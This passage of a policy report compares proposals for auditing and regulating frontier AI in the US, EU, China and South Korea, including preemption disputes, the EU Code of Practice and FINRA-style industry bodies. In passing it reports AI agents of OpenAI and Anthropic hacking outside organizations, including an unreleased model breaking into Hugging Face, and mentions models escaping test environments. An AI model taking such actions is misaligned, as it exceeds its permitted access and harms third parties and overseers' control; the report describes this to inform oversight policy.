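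Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no license, and that the government could block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the danger could grow during the days a judge may need to understand it.

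In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two of the plan's cells in the table are empty because it is an outline, not a bill.

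| Proposal | Who audits | Are auditors licensed? | Can the government block a model? | State law overridden | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | IVOs | Yes | No separate power in the sponsors' summary, but attorneys general could seek injunctions | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | An outside auditor for compliance; an IVO for the largest developers' safeguards | Only the IVOs | Yes, by emergency order | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Introduced 23 July 2026; not on the House floor by mid-September |
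| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators | No | Only through a court | Some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause | Leaked in October 2026; under revision |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | | Yes, including risky training | | Outline of November 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, the largest developers could have about 18 months before they had to hire an IVO, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing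 rules and companies would then have a year from the first license.

### State law as the price of a federal one

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The sponsors propose that developers accept audits and fines across the country in exchange for a single set of rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan cited the need for uniformity as a reason for the draft.

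Law firms disagree on how much the state rules differ. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. Latham & Watkins thinks a company that complies in California and New York needs only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The case for making state rules uniform is therefore fairly weak for these three laws as they stand. It would be stronger if other states passed different audit rules, or if New York's new AI office used its power to write detailed ones.

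The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) separates laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would preempt. It puts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act in the first group because federal law would contain similar duties. The second group includes a California law that requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. States could not enforce their own laws in either group, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between the two.

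The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, so California could probably continue suing OpenAI under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act, although a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause theirs.

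The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. During that year, California might be unable to enforce SB 53's framework rule before a federal rule had replaced it. A court could avoid this gap by reading "new" to exclude duties that already existed, but the bill also bars states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that the ban covers existing duties too.

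Safety groups object most to what states would lose in the future. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it turns a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. He argues that states have protected the public when Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thinks a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Labor unions and consumer advocates also protested. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. It considered the draft inadequate to the scale of the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

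Recent history supports the case for state action, since California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier models while Congress passed none. A defender of the Illinois bill told the Daily Herald that the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability. Supporters of the federal bill can reply that it would give every state stronger audits than any has now. Trahan's office argues that the three-year limit in the earlier draft would force Congress to return to the subject. The FRONTIER Act dropped that limit, which strengthens Carson's objection.

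The Illinois act offers a compromise by letting the state recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Developers can then comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules, and those that break the federal rules also violate Illinois law. Companies would avoid duplicate audits, and the state could withdraw its recognition if the federal rules became weaker. But every state would have to agree to a similar arrangement, and companies can't count on that.

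### What companies want, and why

OpenAI has changed its position the most visibly. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, after a version of that bill had included audits. In August 2026 it asked California for a stronger law. The following month it backed a House bill that would require outside evaluators inside frontier developers, as Rubio-Licht reported, and called for mandatory safety documentation during frontier training. The change came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when OpenAI had good reason to expect tougher rules whatever position it took.

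Anthropic's support for outside checks has been steadier, but its proposals have varied in strength. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators. The bill Anthropic was circulating would have left evaluators unlicensed and made it hard for the government to block a model. Amodei's November plan emphasized government power more. It is unclear whether the backlash to the leaked bill caused this change.

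Other companies have said less about mandatory audits. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants a standards body to test frontier models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted outside auditors in the September accord but did not commit to supporting a law.

Anthropic says it wants common rules because a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals set the pace, the same reason it gave for rewriting its own policy. A law that binds every developer would fix this, at least within one country. OpenAI has a similar interest. It has complained about the cost and delay of its new security measures, and a law would make its competitors bear the same burden.

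Critics suspect two other motives. One is to get rid of state laws. The leaked Anthropic draft gives this some support, because it would have overridden some of those laws. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough", which suggests a drafting mistake but does not rule out the motive. One test would be whether the companies still support a federal audit law if Congress removes the preemption clause.

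The other suspected motive is to raise rivals' costs. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation to suit itself. An expert raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI's request to California.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act had already answered a version of this charge. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill covered only a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". The thresholds mostly support this, because the heaviest duties would fall on the companies asking for regulation. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also be a greater burden on Anthropic than on a company with no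 frontier model.

The reply is weaker for well-funded challengers with little revenue. A developer that earns $20 million a year and has spent $1 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the Illinois act. If the audit cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the developer's revenue, compared with 0.025% for a company that earns $20 billion. But it would add only about 1.5% to what the smaller company spends on AI, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. There is also a good reason to include such a company, since a model can be dangerous before it earns much money.

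Large companies could also benefit from a law too weak to restrain them. The objections to Anthropic's leaked bill fit that concern better than Sacks's, because the critics wanted stricter requirements for the biggest developers, including Anthropic. The bill would leave evaluators unlicensed and require the government to go to court before acting, which would be strange choices for a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals.

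## Voluntary codes and standards as proof of legal compliance

The European Union gives frontier developers broad legal duties and lets them show compliance by following a more detailed, voluntary text. This text is a code of practice for general-purpose models and will be a set of technical standards for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, but the standards are late. In China, regulators can in practice require companies to meet a recommended standard before launching a product. South Korea encourages companies to get certified but does not require it.

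### From the AI Act to the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on those whose models present "systemic risk", which broadly means the models are advanced enough to do serious harm across the EU. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these include models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The developer's revenue doesn't matter, so Tarnfield would have these duties if it offered its model in the EU.

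Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 55*, requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect their models and hardware from attackers. They must also test their models, including by attacking them. The article does not specify which tests to use or how much risk is acceptable.

A code of practice is supposed to supply the details. *Article 56* requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes of practice". The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, according to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models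 pose systemic risk.

Signing a code of practice is optional. Article 55 lets a developer rely on one to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Following such a standard would give the developer a "presumption of conformity", so officials would have to show that it had fallen short. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

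The Code is weaker proof than a standard would be. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, but this probably matters little in practice, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, had already confirmed that the Code was adequate.

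Suppose Tarnfield signs the Code and then skips a test the Code calls for. Under SB 53, skipping a promised test is itself a violation. In the EU, the AI Office would still have to show that Tarnfield had breached Article 55, but Tarnfield would have lost its best evidence of compliance. If Tarnfield had never signed, it could offer its own framework as evidence and try to persuade officials that it was good enough. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

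### How capability thresholds entered the Code

Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

These tiers are a version of the capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the time the Code appeared, so its drafters had working examples to borrow from.

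The Code asks for measurable risk tiers, which is stricter than the often vague thresholds companies had set. It also names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic signed the Code, so the framework it gives the AI Office needs a tier for cyberattacks, even though its own policy of July 2026 has no such threshold. The Code also requires a tier that the model has not reached. This resembles Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, which it dropped four months before the Code appeared.

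Companies still choose how high to set each tier, but the AI Office, unlike officials in California, does not have to accept their choice. Article 55 requires a developer to mitigate the risk, not just to follow its own framework. If Tarnfield set its threshold for biological weapons far too high and followed its framework perfectly, the AI Office could still argue that the company had broken the law.

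### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission now lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite worrying that the Act and the Code would slow Europe's development of AI.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. It said at the time that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far.

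Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Companies have good reasons to sign the EU code of practice. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in law, because officials take commitments under a code into account when they set a fine (European Commission, *Article 101*). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, which shows that a large company could say no, but the lighter burden for signatories does put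 pressure on companies that don't sign.

### High-risk products and the missing standards

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These apply to a product and its use, whereas Article 55 applies to the model. Tarnfield's model is not a high-risk system by itself, but a tool that used the model to rank job applicants would be.

The maker of a high-risk system must check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring, the maker does this itself. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, may need an outside check by a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated as competent and reported, or "notified", to the Commission. If the AI is part of a product that has its own safety law, such as a medical device, the maker follows the procedure in that law, which may also require a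 notified body.

Standards can determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body.

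The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the AI standards in 2025. In July 2026, legislators cited the delay and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
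| Duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Notified bodies are also in short supply. As a stopgap, bodies that already certify products under certain other EU laws can assess the AI in those products if they meet some of the AI Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

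The delay shows a weakness of relying on voluntary standards. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but they found it so hard to prepare for the binding rules without them that legislators postponed those rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products. The Code reduced this problem for general-purpose models because it was ready about three weeks before the duties covering those models began.

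### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Officials can also demand documents and order a company to reduce a risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets evaluators demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. They can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity. OpenAI's embedded assessors have far less access, and they need OpenAI's agreement to get it.

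The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The agreements with developers that give assessors such as Apollo Research and METR useful experience could therefore also count against their independence.

The largest fine is 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with €20 billion, the maximum is

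3% × €20 billion = €600 million

This is hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Even so, the fine alone might not deter a breach. If a breach were worth 1% of annual turnover, as in the earlier examples, the company would still expect to gain unless the chance of a maximum fine were above one in three (1% ÷ 3%). The power to take a model off the market could be a stronger deterrent, because it could cost the company much more. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

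A company under investigation can also offer commitments to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding. These commitments can address the company's particular failure more closely than a general code can.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers, had found the Commission's approach very cooperative until then.

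In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

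The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, and some lawyers say that this exemption applies to the incidents. The AI Office could cite Article 55, which covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as requiring a developer to deal with the risks of a model's development once it puts that model on the market. But the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so this reading might not cover it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

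The Commission has publicly taken a firm line. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Others think the AI Office has been too passive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could give it another source of information.

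Staffing may limit how often it can use its powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. At that rate, the unit could run about fourteen such studies at once if it did nothing else. That is enough to examine the leading developers occasionally, but not to check every new version of every model.

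### China and South Korea

Chinese law distinguishes between mandatory and recommended national standards. Companies can in principle ignore a recommended standard, but regulators can make that difficult by using the standard to decide whether a product may launch.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to register them with the authorities. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on how to do the assessment. For example, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The document was not a law, but companies that wanted to register a service had a strong reason to follow it. In 2025 it became the basis for a recommended national standard.

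The rules on labeling AI-generated content went further, from voluntary to mandatory in about two years. The same committee published a voluntary guide in August 2023, and by September 2025 companies had to follow a regulation and a mandatory national standard.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that include testing models for dangers and setting up safety teams. An industry alliance with close ties to the government organized the commitments. The labeling rules show how such commitments could become law, though these particular ones may not. The existing chatbot tests would also be a poor basis for rules on catastrophic risk, because they focus mostly on banned content, discrimination and individual rights.

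South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The Act encourages certification rather than requiring it. The government can support organizations that test and certify AI, and companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or lending, should try to get certified. Public agencies must give priority to certified products when they use high-impact AI.

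This gives companies a commercial reason to seek a certificate, much as demand from private customers does for ISO/IEC 42001. The incentive matters most to companies that sell to the government, and a frontier developer with few public contracts could ignore it. The legal pressure is also light, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

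| Voluntary text or certificate | Who writes or issues it | What a company gains | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with input from companies and others | Evidence of compliance, and possibly a smaller fine | It must show compliance another way |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards organizations | A presumption of conformity | It must show compliance another way, and some products need a notified body |
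| Chinese recommended standard | National standards committees | An easier path through registration | It may be unable to launch |
| South Korean certificate | Certification bodies with government support | Priority with public agencies | It may lose public customers |

### Companies as authors of their own rules

Critics of these arrangements object that companies help write the rules that officials later judge them by. The EU's procedure gives this objection some support. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all model developers to "participate" in drafting a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had separate workshops with the drafters. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

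Defenders reply that regulators could not have written a workable code alone. Developers and specialist evaluators invented many of the methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and officials who ignored them might have required tests that nobody could run. The companies also did not write the final text. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 participants.

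The risk tiers suggest that the drafters used the companies' ideas without simply accepting their terms, since the Code is more demanding than most company frameworks were. Meta's rejection of the Code also suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. But the Code leaves it to companies to propose how much risk is acceptable. The argument from expertise is much weaker here, because although developers may know best what a test can measure, that does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept.

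The same concern is stronger for harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The committee's standards will also have more legal force than the Code, because a company that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity.

The Act lets the Commission write binding common rules to replace a code that the AI Office finds inadequate. To do this well, the Commission would need enough experts of its own to recognize a weak code and write better rules. The July amendment requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

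## Industry standards bodies and licensed private regulators

A government without enough experts can let private bodies do part of the regulating. It might supervise one industry organization that writes and enforces rules for its members, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Or it might license several private regulators, let them compete for clients and judge them by results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body modeled on FINRA, but no public agency supervises the version that emerged in September 2026, and it has no known power over companies that don't join.

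### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA's staff examine these firms and can seek fines, suspensions or expulsion. Members have to take the staff seriously because an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. They can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

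FINRA needs the SEC's permission to change its rules. Its board approves a proposal and then files it with the SEC, according to Investment Executive's *FINRA seeks reforms to modernize, ease costs*. The SEC publishes the proposal so that outsiders can object, as it did in January with its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) on underwriting and private sales of securities. FINRA (2026) accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them, which gives its staff less reason to fine firms to raise money.

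Member firms elect some of the board, with small and large firms voting for separate seats, as FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes. Governors who represent the public outnumber those from the industry. This public majority goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had not properly overseen the Nasdaq stock market, which it owned, and that the dealers who traded there had too much influence over NASD's enforcement. The SEC made NASD accept 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public representation.

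FINRA now wants to end the public majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board with one or two more industry governors than public ones. A 13-member board could have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the 1996 case ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff decide whom to punish. The sale did remove one conflict, but brokers would still gain from lenient rules and would have a majority on the board that proposes them.

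A public majority does not guarantee good supervision either. In 2009, a committee that FINRA set up to review its examinations concluded that FINRA had missed chances to catch the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI body of this kind on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier. Its developer would hand it over up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

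Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would also cover foreign and open models, whereas the government's June review reportedly exempts open ones. Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to create its own later and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. He also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

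The industry would provide most of the funding for the watchdog Demis Hassabis proposed. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. Under his plan, a developer whose model failed during the voluntary period could still release it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from its first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

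The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It drafted an executive order, which stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against such a body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

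### The September talks

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

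SAFA would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, and approve auditors. It would also work out how companies should implement their existing voluntary commitments. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

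| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, if they trade securities for the public | Not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US | No known way to compel them |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC, which approves its rules | The federal government | No public body |
| How does it check companies? | Its staff examine them | It tests their models before release | It supports outside tests and may run its own |
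| What can it do to a company that fails? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Eventually, keep the model off the US market | Powers not set out |
| Who controls the board? | A public majority, for now | An independent majority | Not settled |

SAFA therefore resembles FINRA in writing standards but lacks most of its power to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of SAFA's enforcement powers. The founders could sign contracts that let SAFA fine them, but a contract can't bind a company that refuses to sign, and a member that objected to a ruling could leave. Leaving might embarrass the company, but it could still sell its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA has to stop trading.

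李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Five days after the news about SAFA, Meta and Nvidia joined Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House accord. The accord also calls for outside auditors and shared standards, but it creates no body to approve the auditors or enforce the standards. SAFA could do both if Meta and Nvidia were willing to accept rules from a body that their chief executives had helped to keep outside government control.

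The Long-Term Stock Exchange, another private body, has since filed proposals with the SEC that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange can enforce its rules against the companies that list on it, and the SEC supervises exchanges much as it supervises FINRA. But a developer that disliked these rules could list elsewhere or stay private.

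### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a competitive version of private regulation in their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government decides the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every company in the market must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes and enforces the detailed requirements. The government checks the regulators' results and takes away the licenses of those that fall short.

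Unlike hiring an auditor, hiring a private regulator would be mandatory for Tarnfield, the invented developer, and Tarnfield would have to obey the regulator it chose. If that regulator demanded two months of manual testing and a competing regulator could find the same dangers overnight with better software, Tarnfield would switch. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition will produce better methods faster than a public agency could.

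But Tarnfield might also switch because the competitor was less strict. Suppose a lenient regulator earns G in extra fees each year and has a chance q of losing a license worth V. If it cares only about money, leniency pays when

G > q × V

If a private regulator could earn $10 million in extra fees by being lenient, but would lose a license worth $200 million if caught, the government would have to catch lenient regulators at least 5% of the time to remove the financial incentive.

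Accident records would be enough to catch lax regulators if accidents were common, as they are with cars, but they are much less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year and a lax regulator lets its clients run a 1% chance. The lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of a spotless record after ten years, compared with about 99% for a regulator that met the target. The government could hardly tell the two apart by their records, and might not discover the difference until a catastrophe happened.

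The government could instead count smaller failures, such as models escaping from test environments, and retest a sample of the models that each regulator had approved. It could also assign regulators to developers so that no developer could choose a lenient one, although this would reduce competition between regulators. All of these remedies require the government to understand frontier models fairly well, and its lack of expertise was a main reason to delegate. However, it would still need fewer experts than if it examined every developer itself.

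### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have set up a voluntary version of this market. Under its early text, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for limiting dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. The Attorney General could have revoked an organization's designation.

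Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill offered companies protection from lawsuits as an incentive. In an early version, a developer whose certified model injured someone or damaged property could use the certificate as an affirmative defense, which can defeat an otherwise sound claim. Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the bill, came to favor a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could then still win by proving that the developer had been careless. A later rewrite called the private bodies independent verification organizations, the term that the FRONTIER Act also uses, and had a new state commission choose them. The bill stalled in 2025, and the legislature never passed it.

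Protection from lawsuits can replace one reason to be careful with another. Suppose Tarnfield's product has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm, and victims would win half the time. Its expected liability is

2% × $500 million × 50% = $5 million

A safeguard that halved the chance of an accident would save Tarnfield $2.5 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $2 million. If a presumption of reasonable care cut the victims' chance of winning to 20%, the safeguard would save only $1 million, and Tarnfield would not buy it unless its certifier insisted. With a complete defense, the safeguard would save Tarnfield nothing.

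Supporters can reply that lawsuits are a poor guide for developers. Courts take years, juries may not understand the technology, and no company could pay for the worst accidents. A good certifier could require safeguards before anyone got hurt. But if the certifier was lenient, the public would lose some of the protection that lawsuits provide and gain little. A presumption carries less of this risk than a complete defense, because victims can still show a court what the certifier missed. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifiers themselves from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

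### Who pays and who decides

The best argument for an industry body is that developers have the experts, money and computers needed for large-scale testing. Hassabis thinks industry funding is necessary to attract those experts. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). An industry body could also update its tests every few months, as Hassabis wants, while a public agency might need a year to change a rule. FINRA would be a poor example of this speed, since its rule changes have to go through the SEC.

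Industry money also creates the main danger, that the body comes to serve the companies it oversees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, makes the same comparison with the credit-rating agencies of 2008 that Zeltser made about AIUC-1. It describes FINRA's public majority as an imperfect protection, because public members can also acquire conflicts of interest. If the SEC grants FINRA's request, the model that the AI companies chose to copy will lose that protection.

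They propose splitting the work. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, but none of their money would go to the people who define what "safe" means. Research institutes and civil society groups would run the tests. Developers would also have to commit funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Transluce and METR have no such guarantee now. The plan's weak point is the funding for writing standards, which would have to come from governments or donors. If that funding ended, developers would be the obvious alternative source.

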